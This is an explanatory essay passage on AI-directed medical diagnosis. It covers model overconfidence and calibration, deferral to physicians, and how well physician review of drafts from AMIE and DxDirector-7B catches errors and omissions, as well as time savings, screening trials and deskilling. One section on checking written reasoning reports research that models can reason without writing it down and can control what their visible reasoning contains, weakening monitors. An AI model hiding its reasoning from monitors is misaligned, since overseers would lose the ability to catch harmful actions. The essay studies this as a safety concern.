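Calling in a physician when the AI is unsure only works if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* describes calibration as the match between a model's stated confidence and its true likelihood of being correct. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of 100 diagnoses, about 80 of them will be right.

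Medical LLMs tend to be overconfident, and small ones are usually worse. In 2025, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared confidence with accuracy on 2,487 American exam questions. The calibration error, roughly the average gap between the two, was below 10% for GPT-4o, above 20% for Llama 3.1-8b and above 40% for the smallest model. DxDirector-7B is about the size of Llama 3.1-8b but was trained differently, so its calibration error may not be the same. A hospital should measure that error before relying on the model's confidence.

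In the same study, the probability that an LLM assigned to the words of its answer predicted accuracy better than the confidence it stated, although the difference was slight for GPT-4o. This suggests using that probability instead of asking the model how sure it is.

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (November 2025) used this method on clinical problems that the tested models often got wrong. OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini and two DeepSeek models were all overconfident, meaning that they often repeated the same wrong answer. A hospital that ran its AI director five times on the anaemic man could therefore get five diagnoses of poor diet. Disagreement between runs would be a good reason to call a physician, but agreement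 would be weak evidence that the diagnosis was right.

Exam questions normally supply all the information needed to answer them, whereas an AI director starts without most of it. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested LLMs on 500 medical questions under several kinds of uncertainty. When the correct answer was not available, some models were much better than others at declining to answer, and some kept giving wrong answers with high confidence. A director that did the same would make a diagnosis from incomplete findings when it should request another test or call a physician.

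A deferral rule can still work with an overconfident model if the hospital corrects for the overconfidence. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to its diagnoses in certain cases but is right in only 75% of them. A hospital that has checked this can treat 95% as 75%. Suppose also that the physician is wrong in 10% of the same cases, and that the rule calls her in when the AI's chance of error is at least ten percentage points higher than hers. The AI would keep the case based on its stated 5% chance of error, but it should call her in because the true chance is 25%, which is 15 points higher than hers.

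No correction helps if the model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, a 2026 study of AI explanations of radiology findings, found little relationship between the models' stated certainty and their accuracy. The highest correlation for any model was 0.124, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models presented 88% of their worst errors with high confidence, ranging from 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok. AMIE's internal confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy in Boston.

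Training can greatly improve an LLM's ability to recognise that a patient's record leaves the diagnosis uncertain. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025) tested this ability. The best ordinary model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion parameters, scored 5.7%. After training for the task, the same model scored 65.8%, still getting about a third of these judgements wrong. The test used hospital records from a single database, MIMIC, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. Ordinary models did badly partly because nobody had trained them for the task, and the developers of an AI director could add that training.

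Many of the models in these studies are more than a year old, and larger models were generally better calibrated, so the best models of late 2026 may do better. The studies also tested models on questions they were given or on finished records. A hospital using an AI director would need to know how well the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy when it stops asking questions, having chosen all of them itself.

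Until somebody has measured this, a hospital could respond to doubt by restricting the AI rather than handing over the whole case. Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending an AI's actions when the conditions that justified them no longer hold. An AI that normally orders routine tests could be limited to making recommendations in a doubtful case. For the anaemic man, a physician would then decide whether to order the colonoscopy, and the AI could still collect his results and suggest causes. A wrong estimate of doubt would matter less this way, because the AI's work on the case would continue.

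### Looking for doubt in the written reasoning

A supervisor model could also check the director's written reasoning for signs of doubt. If DxDirector-7B wrote that the man's diet seemed normal but then gave diet as the cause, a supervisor with suitable instructions could detect the contradiction and call a physician. This would be a small change, because GPT-4o already receives this reasoning as part of the danger alarm.

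However, this only works if the doubt appears in the text. DxDirector-7B learned from cases that GPT-4o had planned with access to the full record. Their reasoning probably contains few real hesitations, so the model may write confidently even when it is likely to be wrong.

Written reasoning is becoming a less dependable basis for overseeing the most capable models. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests such models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that let a monitor catch an AI's harmful actions are weakening. In the full account of that work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

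In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI team that includes Pachocki (2026) reports that improvements in a model's basic training, and some changes to its design, help it solve problems without writing out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what its written reasoning contains. The team considers both abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but it expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

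This research is mainly about AI agents that do something their developers didn't intend, not diagnostic mistakes. But a supervisor that looks for signs of doubt in a model's reasoning has the same difficulty if the model reaches its diagnosis without writing down the steps. The problem is more pressing for MAI-DxO, which runs on recent general-purpose models, than for the small, older DxDirector-7B.

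The danger alarm depends less on what the director writes, because a potassium level of 6.8 is on record either way. A supervisor could also use the record to decide when doubt about a diagnosis justifies calling a physician. It could check whether the final diagnosis explains every abnormal result and whether anyone has done the tests that would rule out the dangerous alternatives. For the anaemic man, it would find low iron, no recorded cause of bleeding and no colonoscopy, which is enough to call a physician even if the director's reasoning contains no doubt.

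## What the physician can catch when reviewing the AI's work

Even if no rule brings a physician in during an AI-led diagnosis, she can review the result before the patient hears it. The published version of DxDirector depends on this step because physicians keep the final decision. When Google tested such a review, physicians' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in 4 of 60 cases and made them worse in 13.

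Google's test used asynchronous oversight, in which a physician checks the AI's finished work later and the patient receives no diagnosis or plan until the physician approves it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, a version of AMIE built for this purpose. It takes the patient's history and proposes a diagnosis, but it may not give the patient medical advice.

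### A chat, a note and a message to approve

The patient chats with AMIE by text. AMIE takes a general history until it has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses or the chat reaches a length limit. It then asks questions to help distinguish between those diagnoses. At the end, it summarises what the patient has said, asks the patient to correct the summary and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

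A second agent checks every reply for individual medical advice before the patient sees it. This means a diagnosis of that patient, or a treatment, test, referral or change of habits recommended for them. If the agent finds any, it rewrites the reply, up to three times. When one actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, AMIE answered that it couldn't give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

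After the chat, a third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical note in four parts: the patient's account (subjective), findings and measurements (objective), possible diagnoses (assessment) and next steps (plan). It also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and what to do. The physician reviews the case in a "clinician cockpit", which Google designed with the help of ten outpatient physicians. It shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message before either sending the message or requesting a follow-up consultation.

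Vedadi and colleagues tested the workflow in simulated consultations based on 60 scenarios. Half involved conditions that a physician assistant is expected to diagnose or manage alone under British guidance, and the rest involved other conditions. An actor played each scenario three times, once each with AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants have less training than physicians and often work under their supervision. The human clinicians had to follow AMIE's rules, so they typed their questions, withheld all advice, and wrote a note and a message afterwards. Twenty experienced physicians then reviewed the drafts without knowing who had written them, and 19 others rated the results.

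### Reviewers who accepted most drafts and improved few

AMIE did better than the clinicians on most measures. An LLM compared the leading diagnoses with the answer key, and physicians rated the consultations and the edits.

| Measure | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Consultation free of individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
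| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Edits did not improve the diagnoses | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

AMIE also covered 64.2% of the red-flag symptoms on the examiners' lists, which are symptoms that could point to an important diagnosis. The two groups of clinicians covered 40.0% and 51.7%.

The reviewers did less well. They accepted AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 scenarios, but the independent raters considered their decision appropriate in only 30. In another 26, the raters thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly, and in the remaining four they thought there was too little information to decide.

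Edits to AMIE's diagnoses improved their quality in four scenarios (6.7%) and lowered it in 13 (21.7%). If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty. Edits to the plans tended to worsen AMIE's choice of tests but improve its follow-up arrangements.

The 93.3% figure sounds worse than it is, because AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in about four-fifths of the scenarios, so reviewers often had no mistake to correct. They saw a clinically significant reason to edit the assessment in only 36.7% of scenarios. High ratings also have more room to fall than to rise. Vedadi and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why edits, on balance, lowered the ratings of AMIE's diagnoses but raised those of the clinicians' diagnoses, which were worse to begin with. Yet edits improved the clinicians' diagnoses in no more than a fifth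 of scenarios.

Reviewers and raters may also have wanted different things from a note. AMIE wrote long notes, and reviewers often shortened them, for example by deleting the reasons for the diagnoses. A rater might mark down a correct diagnosis if the reasons for it are missing. Some of the edits were clearly useful. In one case, AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then argued that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A reviewer with the transcript beside the note can catch such a mistake, and Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected statements that AMIE had made up.

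None of the clinicians had practised this workflow. Physicians learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and to tell the patient what they think, so they were not used to taking a history without discussing either with the patient. The reviewers had no training in reviewing AI drafts, and several said in interviews that they wanted more ways to contact the patient. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, write that the study probably underestimates clinicians' abilities by a wide margin and report that reviewers found the work mentally demanding.

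Vedadi and colleagues expect that familiarity with AI systems could improve the combined result. It might, though planted errors still misled the physicians in Pakistan after twenty hours of training. The study did not compare trained reviewers with untrained ones, so it can't settle the question.

### When a review adds errors

A review lowers the error rate only if the physician corrects more answers than she spoils. The errors that remain afterwards are the AI's mistakes that she missed and the correct answers that she changed to wrong ones:

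final error = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *s*

Here *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the physician corrects, and *s* is the share of its correct answers that the physician changes to wrong ones.

Suppose an AI diagnoses 1,000 patients and gets 100 of them wrong, an error rate of 10%. If the physician corrects half of the errors but wrongly changes 2% of the 900 correct diagnoses, 50 old errors remain and 18 new ones appear, so the error rate falls to 6.8%. If she corrects only a fifth of the errors and wrongly changes 5% of the correct diagnoses, 80 old errors remain and 45 new ones appear, so her review raises the error rate to 12.5%.

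The table applies both reviews to a worse AI and a better one.

| AI's error rate | After a careful review (corrects 50%, spoils 2%) | After a weak review (corrects 20%, spoils 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.4% | 27.5% |
| 10% | 6.8% | 12.5% |
| 2% | 3.0% | 6.5% |

Both the weak and the careful review reduce errors when the AI is wrong 30% of the time, and both add errors when it is wrong 2% of the time. Review reduces errors only if *c* ÷ *s* is greater than (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*. If the AI's error rate is 10%, the physician has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one. If the error rate is 2%, the physician has to be more than 49 times as likely. This supports the argument by Emanuel and colleagues that human correction could eventually make a good AI's results worse.

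The formula counts all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. A physician who finds one missed cancer and wrongly changes the diagnosis of three sore throats has raised the error rate but may still have done more good than harm. As the AI improves, *c* and *s* may also both fall, because a physician who trusts it more may change fewer of its answers.

### The formula with real physicians

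*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) includes enough detail to fill in the formula. In the experiment, 46 physicians in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change her own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

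That is a good result for the AI as an assistant, but a less favorable one if the physician's final answer counts as a review of the AI's. The published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The physicians' final answers were right in 31 of those 92, so *c* was 34%. Their final answers were wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions in which the AI was right, so *s* was 10.4%. The final error rate was 17.4%, which means that physicians using the AI were less accurate than the AI alone, although it had made them more accurate than they were without it.

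In 61 of those 67 decisions, the physician started with a wrong answer and didn't adopt the AI's correct one. A physician who starts from an AI's draft has no earlier answer of her own, so she would probably reject fewer of the AI's correct answers, but she might also catch fewer of its errors. The questions were narrower than a real diagnosis, so the figures don't directly apply to an AI director.

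The cited sources made a large difference. When the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, she kept her answer in 23 of 25 decisions if she thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if she thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and a physician may judge a source more favourably because the AI's answer has already persuaded her. They are still a reason to worry about DxDirector-7B, whose search model attaches a passage to each of the director's own steps. In its headache case, a careful reader would notice that the passage about a nerve tumour was far off the subject. A closely related passage that doesn't quite support the step would be more dangerous because it is harder to notice.

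### How many errors clinicians find

Studies that count errors in drafts also suggest that reviewers miss many of them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects several results. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted, and they caught missing facts about as often as false ones. In another study, clinicians who had the source document open beside a summary found 50.4% of the omissions. Twelve radiologists who looked for missing words in reports found 61.8% on average, with individual scores from 42% to 92%.

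If the AI gets 10% of answers wrong and the physician corrects 30% of those errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if the physician makes fewer than about 3.3% of the correct answers wrong. Few of these studies measure how often reviewers introduce errors into correct text, so most can't show whether review did more good than harm.

Review works much better for some kinds of error than for others. *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A garbled word often stands out, and a clinician who dictated a note knows what she meant to say. But the physician who reviews AMIE's draft has never met the patient, so she can't compare the draft with her own memory of the conversation.

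Clinicians also screen out many bad drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated check of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages found 0.69 errors per draft at baseline and 0.27 per draft among those that clinicians used. But a larger share of the errors in the used drafts were subtle, such as failing to escalate a case, leaving out advice on when to seek help, or considering too few possible diagnoses. Clinicians seem to have rejected drafts with obvious faults but used some that read well despite omissions.

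### The question nobody asked

Omissions cause much of the serious harm in AI advice. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) presents a safety test that uses real written requests from physicians to specialists. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) summarises the results for 20 LLMs and four clinical AI tools. The systems' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

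An AI that leads a diagnosis can leave a fact out of the note or never ask for it. If the anaemic man tells AMIE that he has lost weight and the note omits this, the physician can find it in the transcript. If AMIE never asks about his weight, she may have no record of the loss to find. The detection rates for omissions in summaries cover only facts that were in the source. Reviewers probably notice unasked questions less often, because they have no text containing the missing information to compare with the note.

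Suppose the man's blood results are on file and AMIE asks about his tiredness, his breathing, his medicines and his diet. He says he eats little meat. AMIE does not ask whether his bowel habits have changed or whether anyone in his family has had bowel cancer. The chat is fairly long and reads like a complete history. A physician would notice the missing questions only if she thought of them herself.

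AMIE's draft plan recommends iron tablets, more iron in his food and another blood count in three months. Each of these is reasonable, so she has nothing to cross out. The plan should also have included a colonoscopy, but the draft doesn't mention one for her to approve or reject.

AMIE also stopped looking for a cause too early, once it had found a plausible one in diet, and it arranged the facts in its note to fit. The patient does have low iron, feel tired and eat little meat, and the assessment explains each of these facts, so a physician would not find the error by checking every sentence against the transcript.

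An experienced physician may well catch this one anyway, because unexplained iron deficiency in a man of 64 is a familiar reason to examine the bowel. Reviewers in the AMIE study often added urgent tests or a higher level of care to the plan, so they could spot some omissions. They would have more trouble with a patient whose danger would be revealed only by a question that nobody asked. AMIE did not ask about roughly a third of the red-flag symptoms on the examiners' lists. Vedadi and colleagues rightly note that a good clinician would not ask about all of them, but the reviewer could not tell which of the missing ones mattered.

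### Transcripts and lists of missing facts

The simplest remedy is to give the physician the full transcript, so she can check whether the AI invented or omitted anything. But reviewers in the AMIE study had the transcript and still improved few of the diagnoses. Reading the transcript also adds to the work of reading notes that were already long.

Software can do some of the comparing, but LLMs are poor at noticing what is missing. Fox and colleagues gave eight versions of an LLM checker pairs of notes, one sound and one with a single error. The checkers scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50–63% when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50%. They did better when the LLM first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but they still missed most omissions. One method of this kind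 detected 24.6% of the notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the sound ones. Another detected 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms.

Two other tools list likely omissions for the physician to judge. *OmitEHR* (2026) reports a test on 25 AI-written hospital summaries, with ten suspected omissions for each. On average, at least one of two clinicians confirmed 5.6 of the ten, but both confirmed only 2.8, so the clinicians often disagreed about what belonged in the summary. In a preliminary test of *CARE* (2026), three clinicians each found more true omissions when the software flagged likely ones, but three people are too few to predict how a hospital's staff would respond.

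All of these tools compare a text with its source, so none of them could find a question that AMIE didn't ask. To catch a missed question, the reviewer needs a checklist that comes from outside the conversation. The examiners in the AMIE study had lists of red-flag symptoms for every scenario. A hospital could write a similar list for each common complaint and show the reviewer which items the AI had skipped. For the anaemic man, the list would include weight loss, bowel habits, family history and a search for bleeding.

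She would also need a way to get the answers. The cockpit only let reviewers send the message or ask for a whole new consultation. In Boston, Brodeur and colleagues had a physician watch each chat live and speak to the patient afterwards, so the physician could ask a missing question at once. An asynchronous system could let the reviewer send the patient two or three questions before approving anything. This seems to be an easy improvement, and the reviewers in Google's study asked for something like it.

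### An opinion before the AI's

A physician who writes down her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's can't simply accept the AI's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recommends this for every case, with disagreements sent to a second clinician. Answering first doesn't guarantee a better decision. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw GPT-4's answer first scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered before seeing it. But answering first helps the review by making disagreements between the physician and the AI visible.

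Those physicians worked from complete cases that other people had prepared. A physician reviewing a diagnosis led by an AI can form an opinion without seeing the AI's conclusion, but she still depends on the questions it asked. If the anaemic man's physician reads only the transcript and the blood results, she may write "iron deficiency, cause unknown" and order a colonoscopy. The AI's draft attributes the deficiency to his diet, and the disagreement reveals that the AI settled on a cause too early. But if the decisive fact is a symptom that AMIE didn't ask about, both of them may reach the same wrong diagnosis.

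Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure how often clinicians and an AI misdiagnose the same cases before they adopt the AI. Clinicians and the AI would diagnose a set of cases separately, and the hospital would count the cases in which both were wrong. In their invented example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). The hospital finds that both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many, so the second opinion offers less protection than you would expect from the separate error rates.

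The proposal is sensible, but it needs a great many cases and nobody has yet tested it in a hospital. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting an AI if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the expected number. They calculate that a pair with unrelated errors would clearly pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases each, and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts diagnose 20,000 cases again. Having each reviewer diagnose the patient first would also take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

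### Checking the reviewers

To know whether its reviews help, a hospital has to estimate *e*, *c* and *s*. Random audits can provide all three if the auditors establish the correct diagnosis independently, then compare it with the AI's draft and the version the physician approved. An auditor who only rereads the draft will tend to miss the same omissions as the reviewer.

Detecting rare, serious errors again requires large samples. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a hospital would need about 1,000 cases to expect ten examples of a harm that affects 1% of patients. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot project in which 31 physicians used an AI to write 7,545 clinic notes in two months and evaluated 356 of them for errors. If 1% of the notes had contained a serious error, a random sample of that size would include about three or four of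 those notes. An audit of this size can reveal common errors but could easily miss a dangerous error that is rare.

Planted errors give a quicker estimate of *c*, because the hospital knows where the errors are. It could insert 100 into the drafts over a few months and count how many the physicians correct. If they correct 30, the true rate for errors like these is probably between about 22% and 40%. Some of the errors should be omissions, such as a colonoscopy deleted from a plan, because otherwise the hospital would learn only how well its physicians spot false statements. The software would also have to restore the correct text before a message reached a patient. Researchers have used planted errors to measure reviewers, but the experiments here don't show whether regular planting would keep physicians alert or just annoy them.

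Following up patients can reveal errors that the AI, the reviewer and an auditor all shared, but only if the hospital waits long enough. In the Boston study, internists looked at patients' records after eight weeks, and the Kenyan trial counted treatment failures within 14 days. Both periods are more likely to reveal a missed infection than a missed tumour that bleeds slowly. After eight weeks on iron tablets, the anaemic man might feel well and have a better blood count, and the hospital could record his diagnosis as correct.

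A blood test some months after he stops the tablets would be more informative. If his haemoglobin has fallen again even though he now eats enough iron, a physician has a strong reason to look for bleeding. The hospital could schedule the test when it approves the first diagnosis, whatever cause the AI and the reviewer suspect. This test would be a poor substitute for an early colonoscopy, because the cancer would have had those months to grow.

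## How much physician work is saved, and what work remains

In tests by Xu and colleagues, DxDirector-7B required about three clinical operations from the physician per case. Commercial general-purpose models typically required four to eight, and open medical models often required nearly ten. Xu and colleagues conclude that their model requires the least physician effort, but they did not time any physicians, because GPT-4o played the physician in the tests.

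### What a count of requests leaves out

Like the training reward, the count gives equal weight to a simple question and a colonoscopy, although the colonoscopy requires a specialist, a nurse and a room. The count also leaves out the time a physician spends typing in results, returning to a case when laboratory results arrive, reviewing the final diagnosis and taking over when the danger alarm goes off.

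A model can make few requests and still get the diagnosis wrong, so it is also useful to count requests per correct diagnosis. On the *New England Journal* cases, DxDirector-7B made three requests per case and was right 38.4% of the time, or about eight requests for each correct diagnosis. GPT-4o was right in 30.8% of those cases. Assuming it made at least four requests per case, it would need 13 or more for each correct diagnosis, so DxDirector-7B still does better on this measure.

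Xu and colleagues also report that 97–98% of DxDirector-7B's requests were useful. GPT-4o counted a request as useful if the specialists' case report mentioned the requested operation. If a physician listens to the anaemic man's lungs and finds them normal, lung disease becomes less likely, but the examination counts as useless if the report on his cancer doesn't mention his lungs. This method also counts an unnecessary test as useful if his physicians ordered it and included it in the report.

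The measure also doesn't penalize missing requests. A model that requests only the man's blood tests and stops at iron deficiency, without requesting the colonoscopy, scores 100%. The 97–98% is good evidence that DxDirector-7B rarely requests things the original physicians didn't do, but it doesn't measure whether the model requested enough.

The model does the diagnostic reasoning, while the physician still has to talk with the patient, examine them and handle the tests. Reasoning is the hardest part of diagnosis, but it may take up only a small part of a consultation.

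### From requests to minutes

A rough formula for the physician's time per patient is:

time = (requests × minutes per request) + review + (takeover rate × full consultation)

Suppose a consultation without AI takes 20 minutes. With the AI, the physician handles three requests per case, at 3 minutes each, and spends 4 minutes reviewing the result. In 10% of cases, she also takes over and gives the patient a full 20-minute consultation, which adds an average of 2 minutes per case. Her average time is 9 + 4 + 2 = 15 minutes, a quarter less than without AI. These figures are invented, and the table shows the effect of changing one of them.

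| Change | Minutes per patient | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 5 |
| Each request takes 5 minutes | 21 | −1 |
| The AI makes six requests | 24 | −4 |
| Review takes 9 minutes | 20 | 0 |
| The physician takes over 35% of cases | 20 | 0 |
| A takeover takes 30 minutes | 16 | 4 |

The number of requests matters a great deal, so Xu and colleagues are right to want fewer. But two extra minutes per request would eliminate the saving, and a physician could easily lose that much time if she has to leave another patient, recall the case and type in a result.

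A takeover rate of 10% is plausible from the danger alarm alone, since the earlier example produced about 99 alarms per 1,000 patients, most of them false. Doubtful diagnoses would add more takeovers. DxDirector-7B was wrong in 36.5% of the ClinicalBench cases. If a perfect deferral rule handed over exactly those cases, the physician would spend 20.3 minutes per patient, slightly more than without the AI. Ordinary patients may be easier to diagnose than those in ClinicalBench, and a physician would also get some of the handed-over cases wrong. Still, a model with that error rate can't be safe and also save much time unless requests and reviews are very quick.

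Takeovers may also take longer than an average consultation, because the AI handles the straightforward patients and the physician has to read what it has already done. But an early alarm would avoid the final review and some of the requests, both of which the formula counts in full.

### The time that reviewers took

Vedadi and colleagues measured how long physicians spent reviewing guardrailed AMIE's drafts. Reviewing took about 40% less time than physicians had spent on full consultations by text in an earlier AMIE study. This is better evidence than a count of requests, but it compares physicians from two different studies. Typing also slows physicians down, so the saving might be smaller compared with spoken consultations.

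The 40% saving does not account for time spent on second consultations. In four of the 60 scenarios, the reviewer did not accept AMIE's message and asked for a follow-up. If each follow-up took as long as a full consultation, the saving would fall to about a third. A real patient might also need an examination or tests, which the simulated consultations did not include.

Scaled to a 20-minute consultation, a physician's review of AMIE's work would take 12 minutes, three times the 4 minutes assumed above. The physician in the example would then spend 23 minutes per patient. A physician using DxDirector-7B might review faster, because she has already met the patient and entered the findings, whereas AMIE's reviewers started from a transcript. AMIE's reviewers also took slightly longer over its notes than over human clinicians' notes, probably because AMIE wrote more. Shorter notes might therefore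 save more physician time than a better diagnosis would.

AMIE saves physicians time by talking with patients, a task DxDirector-7B leaves to a physician. The saving also depends on letting the AI do this without a physician watching. In the Boston study, a physician followed every chat live, which would use up most of the time saved.

### One reader instead of two

AI has saved much more work in image screening, where the evidence is also much stronger. In the Swedish MASAI trial, 105,934 women had mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and two radiologists read those that scored 10, while one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

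*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that this cut the reading workload by 44.2%, while radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. The workload figure seems to count readings. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to a single reader, which gives an average of 1.1 readings instead of 2, or 45% fewer. So we don't know that radiologists spent 44% less time, though the number of readings is a better guide to time than the number of DxDirector-7B's requests, because mammograms are much alike.

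*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. Interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next round, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make an increase with AI of more than about 18% unlikely. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and was equally good at correctly identifying women without cancer. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

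*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter version, in which the AI counts as one of the two initial readers, on 6,904 eye photographs from a hospital in Seoul. The AI and one specialist each read the photograph, and a second specialist decided if they disagreed. This took 1.02–1.11 human readings per photograph, 46–49% fewer than the 2.00–2.10 needed when two specialists read first and a third settled disagreements.

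Accuracy did not change significantly for diabetic retinopathy or blocked retinal veins. For age-related macular degeneration, on which the specialists often disagreed, the result depended on which of them worked with the AI. Two of the three combinations found more cases than the specialists did without AI, and all three raised more false alarms.

The specialists corrected most of the AI's false alarms but far fewer of its misses. For diabetic retinopathy, they corrected at least 90% of the false alarms and only about half of the 37 misses. For macular degeneration, they corrected between 2 and 20 of the 67 misses, depending on the combination. A miss is corrected only if both specialists see the disease, and a photograph the AI misreads is often hard for people too. Baek and colleagues reconstructed these results from readings that specialists had made without seeing the AI's answer, so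 the study couldn't measure automation bias. Two of its four authors work for the company that makes the software.

These savings are unlikely to carry over to AI-led diagnosis. In screening programmes, two physicians read the same images, so an AI can replace one while the other still looks at every image. Most consultations have only one physician, so there is no second physician to replace. A physician reading a screening image also sees the whole image, while one directed by an AI sees only the findings the AI requested.

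### Less expertise at the bedside, more on call

Xu and colleagues want diagnosis to require less expertise as well as less time. They expect the greatest benefit in regions with few doctors. Where patients would otherwise travel far or go undiagnosed, a nurse or junior doctor who follows a good AI director may do far better than she would alone.

These safeguards depend on the clinician's expertise. After an alarm, control passes to "the corresponding human clinician". If that clinician is the junior doctor the model was supposed to help, the doctor must treat the highest-risk patients without the AI's help. Clinicians also need expertise to review the final diagnosis, although the AI director was meant to make that expertise unnecessary.

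A health service could split the work, so that less experienced staff carry out the AI's requests and an expert elsewhere takes over when needed. A physician who sees 24 patients a day for 20 minutes each works eight hours. If ten clinics each see that many patients and hand over 10% of them, the expert gets 24 takeovers, which also fill eight hours. That leaves her no time to review the other 216 diagnoses, which would take about 14 hours at 4 minutes each. She would in practice have to cover fewer than ten clinics, because alarms don't arrive evenly spaced and a patient with a dangerous potassium level can't wait for three others.

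If each clinic relies on its own physician instead, she conducts only two or three full consultations a day. These are the difficult ones, so she has to be good at them, but she gets only about a tenth as much practice as before.

### Whether skills fade

The best-known evidence that physicians lose skill comes from a colonoscopy study that Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published in August 2025. It covered four Polish centres that had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. In the three months before the AI was introduced, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the AI.

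A fall of six percentage points is large, and chance alone would rarely produce it. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspects overreliance on the AI. However, the study compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so the patients may have differed, and *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the fall as an early signal. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against blaming the AI alone (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). According to The Hospitalist, the fall was greater in centres that started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this to mean that skilled endoscopists are vulnerable too, but unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own.

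Later studies found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
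| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last, but for the experienced endoscopists the margin of error allows a fall of about five points, nearly as much as in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal. However, endoscopists may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss.

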